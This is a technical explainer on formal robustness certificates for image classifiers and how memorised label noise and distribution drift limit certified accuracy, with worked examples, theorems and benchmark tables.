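# How label noise and distribution drift affect the formal robustness guarantees of image classifiers

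## What a robustness certificate proves and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one class from a fixed list. Work published in 2013 and 2014 showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier return a different class. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. They can check for them by running attacks, which are algorithms that search for small changes to a given image that change its predicted class. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better search may still find it. Later attacks broke many defences that had withstood earlier ones.

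A formal robustness guarantee is a proof that, for one network and one image, no change within a stated limit alters the predicted class. Published results usually summarize many such proofs as a single percentage, called certified accuracy. That percentage also depends on the test images and their labels, so wrong labels or a change in the images can change it even when every proof is sound.

### Local robustness

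A classifier f is locally robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the maximum norm, every pixel value may change by up to ε. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/255 lets each one change by up to two brightness steps. The Euclidean norm, or l2, is the square root of the summed squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 budget of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

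A certificate proves local robustness at one image, and the certified radius is the largest perturbation budget for which a given method can certify that image. A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

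For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might compute the score 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and answer "bright" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. Its weights are w = (3, −1) and its offset is b = −0.5. The image x = (0.6, 0.3) scores 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0. Under the maximum norm, the worst change of size ε lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The score stays positive while 4ε is below 1.0, so the radius is 1.0/4 = 0.25. At ε = 0.25, this change produces the image (0.35, 0.55), which scores zero and lies on the decision boundary. The Euclidean radius of the original image is 1.0/√(3² + 1²), about 0.316.

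### From one certificate to certified accuracy

Write R(x) for the certified radius at image x and y for the label of that image. Certified accuracy at budget ε is

CA(ε) = E over (x, y) of [f(x) = y] × [R(x) ≥ ε]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over labelled images.

Only the bracket [R(x) ≥ ε] is backed by a proof. It depends on the network's weights and the pixels of one image, but not on the label. Its average is the certification rate, which can therefore be computed on unlabelled images. The bracket [f(x) = y] compares the prediction with a label that may be wrong. The average is defined over a distribution of images that nobody observes in full, so it has to be estimated from a finite test set.

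Suppose a network has certificates for 700 of 1,000 test images and predicts the labeled class for 680 of them. Its certification rate is 70% and its certified accuracy is 68%. If the network was right and the label wrong on ten of the remaining 20 certified images, correcting those labels raises certified accuracy to 69% without changing any proof.

The difference between a stable prediction and a correct one is easy to miss because many verification tools include the label in the property they check. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines the local robustness problem this way, requiring every image within the perturbation budget to receive the given label y₀. If y₀ is wrong, a network whose prediction is correct and stable fails the check, with the unaltered image as the counterexample.

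In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev make a related distinction between an individual guarantee, which is a certificate computed for a given input, and a distributional guarantee, which is a test-set score read as an expectation over images from the data distribution. The distributional guarantee needs statistics as well as proof. A certified accuracy of 65% on 10,000 independent test images has a 95% sampling error of about ±0.9 percentage points, not counting variation between random seeds. This calculation also assumes that nobody tuned the network on those images, but researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a validation set split off from the training data. Every resulting trade-off between ordinary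 and certified accuracy was worse than with tuning on the test set. Some of that gap may come from the smaller training set, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

The average certified radius is the mean of [f(x) = y] × R(x), so a misclassified image counts as zero however stable its prediction. Adversarial risk is the probability that an image has some input within the budget that the model classifies wrongly. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, but attacks give a lower bound and certificates give an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that, at a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, classified 68.39% of images correctly under a strong suite of attacks and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%. If the correct label stays the same within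 the budget, the network's adversarial risk on that test set is between 31.6% and 34.9%.

The enclosure can also be very wide. Melis and colleagues started from a network trained only to resist attacks, which kept 72.41% accuracy under the same suite of attacks, but their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A certified accuracy near zero can therefore reflect the limits of the proof method as much as the fragility of the network.

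### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain a certificate. It passes the whole set of allowed images through the network at once, starting with each pixel as the interval from x − ε to x + ε. Each layer turns its input intervals into output intervals wide enough to contain every value the layer could produce. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the image has a certificate.

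The method is cheap but wasteful, because it treats neurons that share the same pixels as if they could vary independently. A small extension of the two-pixel example shows the loss. Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number through and turn a negative one into zero. Let the score now be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

which again gives 1.0 at (0.6, 0.3). At a maximum-norm budget of 0.25, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.2 and 0.8. Intervals therefore put the lowest score at 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1, and no certificate follows. The true minimum is 0.2. To reach −0.1, x₂ would have to be low in one unit and high in the other.

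Tighter methods track these dependencies. One is CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends. CROWN encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines, then substitutes backwards until the score has a lower bound that is linear in the pixels. The lower line may have any slope between 0 and 1, and a computer can search for the best one. In the example, a slope of one half for the uncertain unit gives the bound (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5. Since x₁ is at least 0.35, the score is at least 0.2, so the certificate exists.

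On larger networks even the best lines leave a gap, which branch-and-bound closes by splitting the problem into cases. It splits on the sign of one uncertain ReLU's input, bounds each half, and splits again wherever a bound is still negative. Once every uncertain unit has a fixed sign, the network is linear on each piece and the answer is exact, but k uncertain units may produce 2ᵏ pieces. Wang and colleagues found a way to include each split condition in the fast bound. In the example, the half with x₁ − x₂ below zero has score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Pixel limits alone bound this score at −0.1, and adding the condition x₂ > x₁ raises the bound to 0.2. Their method ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch-and-bound built on linear programming solvers.

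The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these pieces. It placed first among the 13 tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A verifier of this kind is exact, or complete, meaning that given enough time it returns either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds and CROWN alone are conservative, or incomplete. Their certificates are valid (rounding errors aside), but an image they fail to certify may still be robust. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and in practice the time needed can grow very rapidly with network size. Users therefore set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the verifier doesn't finish in time.

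Training can make networks much easier to verify. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, where the loss measures how badly the output fits the training label. If that label is wrong, certified training pushes the network towards a robust wrong answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak on a general network but become tight once the network adapts to them during training. The strongest recent methods mix interval bounds with attacks and no longer minimise a true upper bound. Their certificates are still valid because a separate verifier issues them after training.

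### Lipschitz bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function is an upper bound on how fast its output can change as its input changes. If a two-class score has constant K, an input change of size ε shifts the score by at most Kε, so the prediction stays the same within a radius of |score|/K. For the linear example, K is 4 under the maximum norm and √10 under the Euclidean norm, so the radii are again 0.25 and 0.316.

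With many classes, the relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of the runner-up. Brau and colleagues give the Euclidean radius as

R(x) = margin / (√2 · L)

where L is the constant of the whole vector of scores. The factor √2 covers the case in which the winning score falls while the runner-up rises. A network whose constant is 1 and whose margin is 0.5 at some image therefore has a certified radius of about 0.35 there.

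A large margin does not by itself make a prediction robust. Brau and colleagues plot a standard 56-layer network whose margin at one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at its image. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid K for any ordinary feed-forward network, but this K is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers instead build every layer with a constant of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances. The certificate is deterministic and requires only one pass through the network, but it is conservative because the score may change more slowly than K allows.

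### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about how the network works inside. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the majority class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the top class. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

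R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

provided p_A exceeds one half. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the runner-up's probability p_B is known as well, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof considers the worst case among all networks with the same p_A, which is the network that would lose the most votes when the image shifts. This network is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift, so for linear classifiers the formula gives the true distance to the boundary. In the two-pixel example with σ = 0.25, about 89.7% of noisy copies keep a positive score, and 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) is again 0.316. For other networks the real radius may be larger, but no method that uses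 only the class probabilities can prove a larger one.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the user samples noisy copies of the image and replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound, which makes the certificate statistical. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and accepts a failure probability of 0.001 per certificate. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which limits R to roughly 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. This is why the paper's certified accuracy at this noise level on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, drops from 34.8% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not a single noise-free run of the underlying network.

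### Label noise and distribution drift

Label noise means labels that differ from the true class. Uniform noise flips each label with the same probability, called the noise rate. At a rate of 10%, one cat photograph in ten is labeled as another class, regardless of what the photograph looks like. Human mistakes are less uniform. They can depend on the class, as when annotators confuse wolves with huskies but not with unrelated classes, or on the image, as when they label a blurred cat as a dog more often than a sharp one. A weak label comes from a cheap, imperfect source, such as the web tag "jaguar" on a picture of a car. A pseudo-label comes from another model, as when an older classifier labels a new street scene "no pedestrian" and the next classifier trains on that label.

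Label errors in the training set influence the weights, and therefore both the predictions and the radii, while label errors in the test set affect only [f(x) = y]. Labels can also disagree because an image is ambiguous. If half of careful readers see a handwritten mark as a 1 and half as a 7, no classifier can match their labels more than half the time. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on it.

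Distribution drift is a difference between training and deployment data. In covariate drift the images change, as when fog covers a camera's view of the same road signs. Existing certificates remain valid for the old images, but each foggy image needs its own. In label drift the class frequencies change, as when a wildlife camera records fewer bears in winter. If the images within each class look the same as before, each class keeps its certified accuracy, and overall certified accuracy changes only because the classes are weighted differently. A network with 90% certified accuracy on one class and 50% on another scores 70% overall when the classes are equally common and 58% when the second class is four times as common. Concept drift changes which label an image should get but leaves every certified radius unchanged. For example, a hospital may revise its grading scale so that the same retinal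 scan moves from "mild" to "moderate".

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent figures on standard image sets. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the same classifier gets right.

| Images | Norm and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | maximum, 0.1 | bound propagation | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
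| MNIST | maximum, 0.3 | bound propagation | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 2/255 | bound propagation | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | bound propagation | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | maximum, 1/255 | bound propagation | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
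| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 0.5 | smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | Sun and colleagues |

The networks behind these rows vary widely in size. Melis and colleagues certify a seven-layer convolutional network of the kind usually used to test exact verifiers. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network, of up to two billion parameters, for each budget. Their CIFAR-10 figure comes from a 512-million-parameter network trained partly on artificially generated images. The smoothing results on ImageNet combine a 552-million-parameter model that removes the noise with a 305-million-parameter classifier. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius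 of 0.5.

Smoothing has the highest ImageNet figures in the table but requires thousands of network runs per image. On CIFAR-10, with smaller models, Sun and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per certificate on one graphics card. They also propose a variant that chooses the noise level for each image. It reaches 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, slightly below the table's results for a fixed noise level, but still certifies 17.0% at radius 2.0.

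Progress under the maximum norm has been slow at larger budgets. Kaulen and colleagues found that the 2018 interval method, when properly tuned, is still among the best at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. SortNet, an older design with a built-in Lipschitz bound, has the highest figure that Melis and colleagues list for that setting, 40.39%. At smaller budgets, tuning matters about as much as new methods. Kaulen and colleagues gained about two points on Tiny ImageNet with an existing method, while Melis and colleagues report an average gain of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with their new method.

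Rows that use different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 permits a Euclidean change of up to 0.43, about three times the l2 budget of 36/255. The 81.7% and 65.08% on that dataset therefore measure robustness to different sets of perturbations.

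## How memorised label errors shrink the region where a classifier is stable

Large neural networks can fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones, and still classify most new images correctly. Researchers call a classifier that fits every training label an interpolator, and they call the overfitting benign when fitting the wrong labels does little harm to test accuracy. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that benign overfitting happens only in certain settings, and that almost all the theory for neural networks assumes data with far more dimensions than examples.

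*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that every interpolator stores all of the label noise, however well it predicts, so good test accuracy is not evidence that a network has ignored the label errors. In the paper's running example, which has 4,096 training points and 0.595 bits of noise per label, every interpolator stores about 2,437 bits of noise.

Memorised label errors reduce stability because two images with different predictions can't have certified radii that sum to more than the distance between them. Otherwise, the classifier would have to assign two classes to any input inside both neighbourhoods. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog" and lies at distance 0.3 from a correctly labelled one. If a network fits both labels and has a certified radius of 0.1 at the first image, its radius at the second is at most 0.2. If both images were labelled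 "cat" and the network fitted those labels, the two neighbourhoods could overlap.

### Why test accuracy can stay high

Suppose each image is a single number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always "cat". With a noise rate of 1%, about ten of 1,000 training images will be labelled "dog". A classifier that outputs "dog" at exactly those values and "cat" everywhere else fits every training label. It also makes no mistakes on new images, since the probability that a new image equals one of those values is zero.

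At a perturbation budget of 0.01, however, every image within 0.01 of one of the ten values has an adversarial example. Each value affects an interval of length 0.02, so with ten randomly placed values, about 18% of all images have adversarial examples. With 10,000 training images and the same noise rate, there are about 100 such values and the share rises to about 87%, although clean accuracy is 100% in both cases.

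Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) described this mechanism in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* for interpolators whose error rate converges to the Bayes error. As the training set grows, any amount of label noise leads to wrongly classified training points in every region where data occur.

In the example, more data made the classifier less robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a version of this effect for models that predict a number, and called it the curse of sample size. Their result covers every method whose predictions come within some tolerance t of each noisy training value. Under attack, the squared error of any such method has an extra term. For an input x, this term is the largest value of (|ξ| − t)² among the training points within the attacker's budget of x, where ξ is the error in a training value and errors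 smaller than t count as zero.

The attacker increases the prediction error by moving x onto the nearby training point with the largest label error. If 100 training points with normally distributed errors lie within reach, the largest error is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, and more data bring more points within reach. A loose enough fit removes the extra term. Without an attack, some interpolators still reach the best possible rate of convergence in this setting. The theorem concerns regression, so it does not directly limit the certified accuracy of a classifier.

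### A theorem that caps certified accuracy

For classifiers, any lower bound on adversarial risk is also an upper bound on certified accuracy. If an image counts towards certified accuracy at budget ε, the classifier returns the correct class at every input within ε, so the image does not count towards adversarial risk. Provided the test labels are correct,

certified accuracy at ε ≤ 1 − adversarial risk at ε

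and this holds for every certification method. The certification rate can be higher, because it also includes images with a stable but wrong prediction. It can exceed the cap by at most the error rate on unaltered images.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved a lower bound of this kind that holds for every interpolator, whatever its architecture or training method. Their Theorem 2 uses the following quantities:

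- μ is the distribution of images, each of which has one true class out of two.
- m is the number of training images, drawn independently from μ.
- η is the noise rate.
- C is any closed and bounded region of image space, and μ(C) is the probability that an image falls in it.
- N is the covering number of C, meaning the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover C.
- δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.

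If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · log(2N/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4 at budget ε.

Corollary 3 takes C to be the whole region in which images occur, so that μ(C) = 1. The adversarial risk is then at least 1/4, and certified accuracy is at most 3/4. If 1,000 balls cover that region and δ = 0.05, the corollary requires about 850,000 training images at a noise rate of 10%, and 8.5 million at a noise rate of 1%. Both training sets contain about 85,000 wrong labels, because the result depends on having enough errors to reach every part of the region.

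One of the two true classes must hold at least half of the probability in C. For the proof, we cover that class with N balls of radius ε/2, so any two images in the same ball are at most ε apart. We then discard each ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. We discard at most N balls, which together hold less than half of the class, so the remaining dense balls hold at least half.

With high probability, at least μ(C)m/4 training images belong to the chosen class. Each has a probability of at least η/(2N) of landing in a given dense ball with a wrong label. The probability that none does is at most exp(−μ(C)mη/(8N)), which is at most δ/(2N) by the condition on m. Summing over all the balls, the probability that any dense ball lacks a mislabelled image is at most δ/2. If every dense ball contains one, then every image of the class in a dense ball is within ε of a mislabelled training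 image, where the classifier returns the wrong class. These images make up at least half of the class, and the class makes up at least half of C, so their total probability is at least μ(C)/4.

The figure of 3/4 comes from the two halvings and is not a natural limit. Keeping more of the balls and counting both classes raises the guaranteed risk, which approaches 1 with unlimited data. The proof requires the network to fit the wrong labels but never uses the correctly labelled images, so it still covers a network that misclassifies some of those.

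An earlier theorem in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) required a set of balls that each hold a minimum share of the data and contain images of only one class. Paleka and Sanyal doubted that such balls exist in real image sets. Their plots of CIFAR-10 suggest that images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class.

### Why the bound is empty for MNIST

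The covering number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and an MNIST image has 784. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.2, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of length 0.2, so it takes five cubes to cover the range of one pixel and 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, to cover all possible images. With the other factors in the theorem and a noise rate of 10%, this gives a requirement of about 10⁵⁵³ training images. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher estimate of 10⁷⁸⁴ and compare it with a training set of 50,000 images. The theorem guarantees nothing for a training set of that size with this choice of C.

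Real digits fill only a tiny part of the cube, and the theorem allows any choice of C. Suppose 20% of a data set consists of near-identical images that all fit in one ball of radius ε/2. Then N is 1, and at a noise rate of 10%, about 1,500 training images are enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%. A camera that records the same empty corridor for hours might produce data like this. For a varied set of photographs, nobody knows whether there is a region that has high probability and can be covered by a few balls, and finding the best such region may be intractable.

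A better proof can't remove the problem in general, because a classifier can sometimes fit noisy labels and remain robust. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which images are spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the true class depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Like the classifier in the one-number example, theirs returns the memorised label at each training image and the true class everywhere else. For any Euclidean budget below 1/4 and any noise rate below 1, its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows, even with 1.01ᵈ training images.

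Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart. A new image therefore has practically no chance of lying within a distance of 1/4 of a memorised error. Very few images lie near the true class boundary either. 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Any cap on certified accuracy at realistic sample sizes must therefore rest on further assumptions about the images or the classifier. An important assumption concerns the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

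### What attacks find in networks trained on flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues measured the effect with attacks rather than certificates. In their smallest experiment, toy-MNIST, each example is one of two images, a 0 or a 1, with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. They drew 4,000 training examples, flipped a share of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss while keeping the total change within a budget, here 64/255 in the maximum norm.

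The variance of the pixel noise determined whether the network could memorise the wrong labels. At a variance of 0.1, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.5, it fitted all of them, and test error rose, but adversarial error rose more. At 0.3, when there were few wrong labels, the network did not fit them, and both errors were zero. Once it began to fit them, adversarial error rose rapidly while test error remained very low.

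In a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal representation of the images, most adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as the pocket explanation predicts. The network fitted the wrong labels late in training. By iteration 20, it separated the correctly labelled images well and had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the wrong labels.

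The same pattern appeared on the full MNIST set and on CIFAR-10, where Sanyal and colleagues trained the standard architectures ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. Adversarial error jumped as the noise rate rose, while test error grew much more slowly. From the published CIFAR-10 curve for DenseNet121, Paleka and Sanyal read off that attacks reached 80% adversarial error at a budget of 0.004 when the noise rate was 10%, and at a budget of 0.001 when it was 70%. No verifier could therefore give the network with 10% noise a certified accuracy above 20% at a budget of 0.004, which is roughly one brightness step (about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1).

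Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels alone doesn't make a network robust, and they suspect that poorly chosen internal features also contribute to this fragility. The experiments show how much more vulnerable label noise makes networks that already had no protection against attacks.

The CIFAR-10 figures also show how much the covering theorem leaves unexplained. If images varied in only k dimensions, the theorem would make the required noise rate proportional to 1/εᵏ. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.004 would then reduce the rate by a factor of 4ᵏ. The observed factor is 7, which gives k of about 1.4. Photographs of animals and vehicles can't be described by one or two numbers, so something other than the density of errors must affect the required noise rate.

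### Wide pockets

Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that networks make the pockets around mislabelled points much wider than necessary. They illustrate this with images that lie on a line in a plane. One type of classifier changes its answer only at the mislabelled points, and its adversarial risk is small. Another gives the wrong label throughout a T-shaped region around each mislabelled point. The thin stem of the T touches the line only at that point, but the wide head extends over the neighbouring images at a height of less than ε. Although the classifier labels those images correctly, a small upward change moves them into the head. Both types fit the same labels and have the same test accuracy. With about 1/η training images, and so only a handful of wrong labels, the second type's adversarial risk is already a constant that doesn't shrink with ε.

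They looked for this shape in a small, real network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The training data were 50 points with three coordinates, the third of which was almost constant, and 10% of the labels were flipped. The network fitted all the labels, including the flipped ones. When the third coordinate was 0.04, the network assigned almost the entire plane to one class, and at −0.04 it assigned almost all of it to the other. Changing the third coordinate by 0.04 could therefore change the predicted class of nearly every point, even though the data hardly vary in that direction. Within the plane of the data, the exposed area was much smaller. Three repetitions with new data gave similar results.

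This is an illustration, not a measurement on photographs. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, the number of training images needed to force a constant adversarial risk grows only polynomially with the number of pixels and hidden units. A proof would establish a cap on certified accuracy for data sets of realistic size.

### Human mistakes do less damage than random ones

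Most experiments flip labels at random, which is close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal compared uniform noise with an attacker who chooses which mislabelled images to insert into the training set. They proved that uniform noise causes at least half as much adversarial risk from wrong labels as the attacker does, provided that the uniform noise case has twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor. Random errors spread over the whole distribution, so they eventually hit every region that an attacker would pick.

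Human labelling errors are distributed differently from uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal used new labels for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each label was the majority choice of three people, and about 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit these labels completely, and trained others on the original labels and on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. Under PGD attacks, uniform noise reduced robustness more than human errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

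A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all images fall into ten common types, the other half fall into 1,000 rare types, and one memorised error exposes all images of its type. If 100 errors fall at random, about 50 land among the common types and almost certainly hit all ten, so the errors expose more than half of all images. If all 100 errors fall among the rare types, they expose at most 100 types, or 5% of images. Paleka and Sanyal proved a general version of this comparison.

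Memorisation scores measure how much worse a network does on a training image if that image is left out of training. A high score indicates an unusual image. In CIFAR-10, the images that people had mislabelled had higher average scores than the rest, which suggests that human errors fall more often on unusual images. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the loss of robustness, and experiments with random flips probably overstate the harm from ordinary annotation errors at the same rate. Errors from an automatic labelling rule could be worse than human ones if the rule fails on a common type of image.

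### Are training images far enough apart?

The sphere example works because its images are far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the corresponding distances in four real image sets, measured in the maximum norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, and the smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label.

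| Image set | Test to training | Training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

All the distances are more than twice the usual budget, so neighbourhoods of that size around differently labelled images don't overlap. The SVHN figure leaves out three training images. One is very noisy, and the other two are identical but labelled differently, so no classifier can fit both. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

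Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is robust to any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image that moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so the prediction doesn't change. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

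The construction does not require the labels to be correct. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of at least 0.212 between any two training images with different labels, so each mislabelled image is at least that far from the correctly labelled images of its true class. They also found that every test image is at least 0.220 from any training image with a different label. A classifier could therefore fit all the existing errors in CIFAR-10 without those errors making any test image vulnerable to perturbations of size 8/255.

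The table doesn't cover distances within a class, which matter once labels are flipped because two images of the same class can then have different labels. Paleka and Sanyal's plots suggest that distances within and between classes are similar in CIFAR-10. If so, a classifier could fit most random flips robustly as well, except those that give near-duplicates different labels. The damage in the attack experiments would then come mostly from how networks fit the errors, not from a lack of space between images.

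Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any training set size, there are families of two-class problems in which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple linear classifier with 100% test accuracy is easy to learn. These problems are artificial, but they show that robustness isn't always learnable when images of different classes are separated, even with perfect labels.

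### Label noise and the Lipschitz constant

A network that fits different labels at two nearby images has to change its score quickly between them. If its score is +1 at one image and −1 at another, and the images are a distance s apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/s. A flipped label usually reduces the smallest distance between images with different labels, so the constant should rise.

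Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They measured steepness as the largest rate of change of the scores at any training image. This is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, but it seems close. In a two-dimensional example it was 135.8, while a dense search of the whole input range found 144.2 and the product of the layers' constants, an upper bound, was 389.1.

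The measured Lipschitz constant rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could still fit them. It fell once the share passed what Khromov and Singh call the memorisation threshold. Wider networks reached this threshold at higher noise levels, and very wide ones fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

The fall is easiest to understand in the extreme case where labels of +1 and −1 are assigned by coin flips. If the network is too small to memorise them, its best prediction is zero everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0.

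The certified radius is margin/(√2 · L), so on the rising part of the curve, doubling the constant L halves the radius if the margin stays the same. On the falling part, a smaller L does not necessarily improve the certificates, because the margins may shrink as well. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier that always outputs "frog" has an unlimited certified radius at every image but a certified accuracy of 10%.

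These measurements describe how steep the networks actually are, but a verifier can only prove an upper bound on steepness, which may be much higher. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants exceeded the measured value by about 40 orders of magnitude, so certificates based on that product would be useless with or without label noise. Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can't become steeper than that, so a memorised error instead reduces the margins of the images around it.

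### What pockets do to a smoothed classifier

Memorised label errors affect randomized smoothing differently, because its certificate covers the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not the network's prediction on the image itself. The vote need not reproduce every training label, even if the network does, so Paleka and Sanyal's theorem doesn't apply to it. The isolated points that the sphere classifier memorises have no volume, so noisy copies never land on them and they don't affect the vote.

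Wide pockets can reduce the certified radius because they take votes away from the correct class. Suppose that, without label noise, a network assigns the correct class to 99% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5. The certified radius is then about 1.16. Now suppose that the network has memorised label errors and the resulting pockets reduce the share to 90%. The prediction stays the same, but the radius falls by 45%, to about 0.64. The shares in this example are assumed, and the calculation ignores sampling error.

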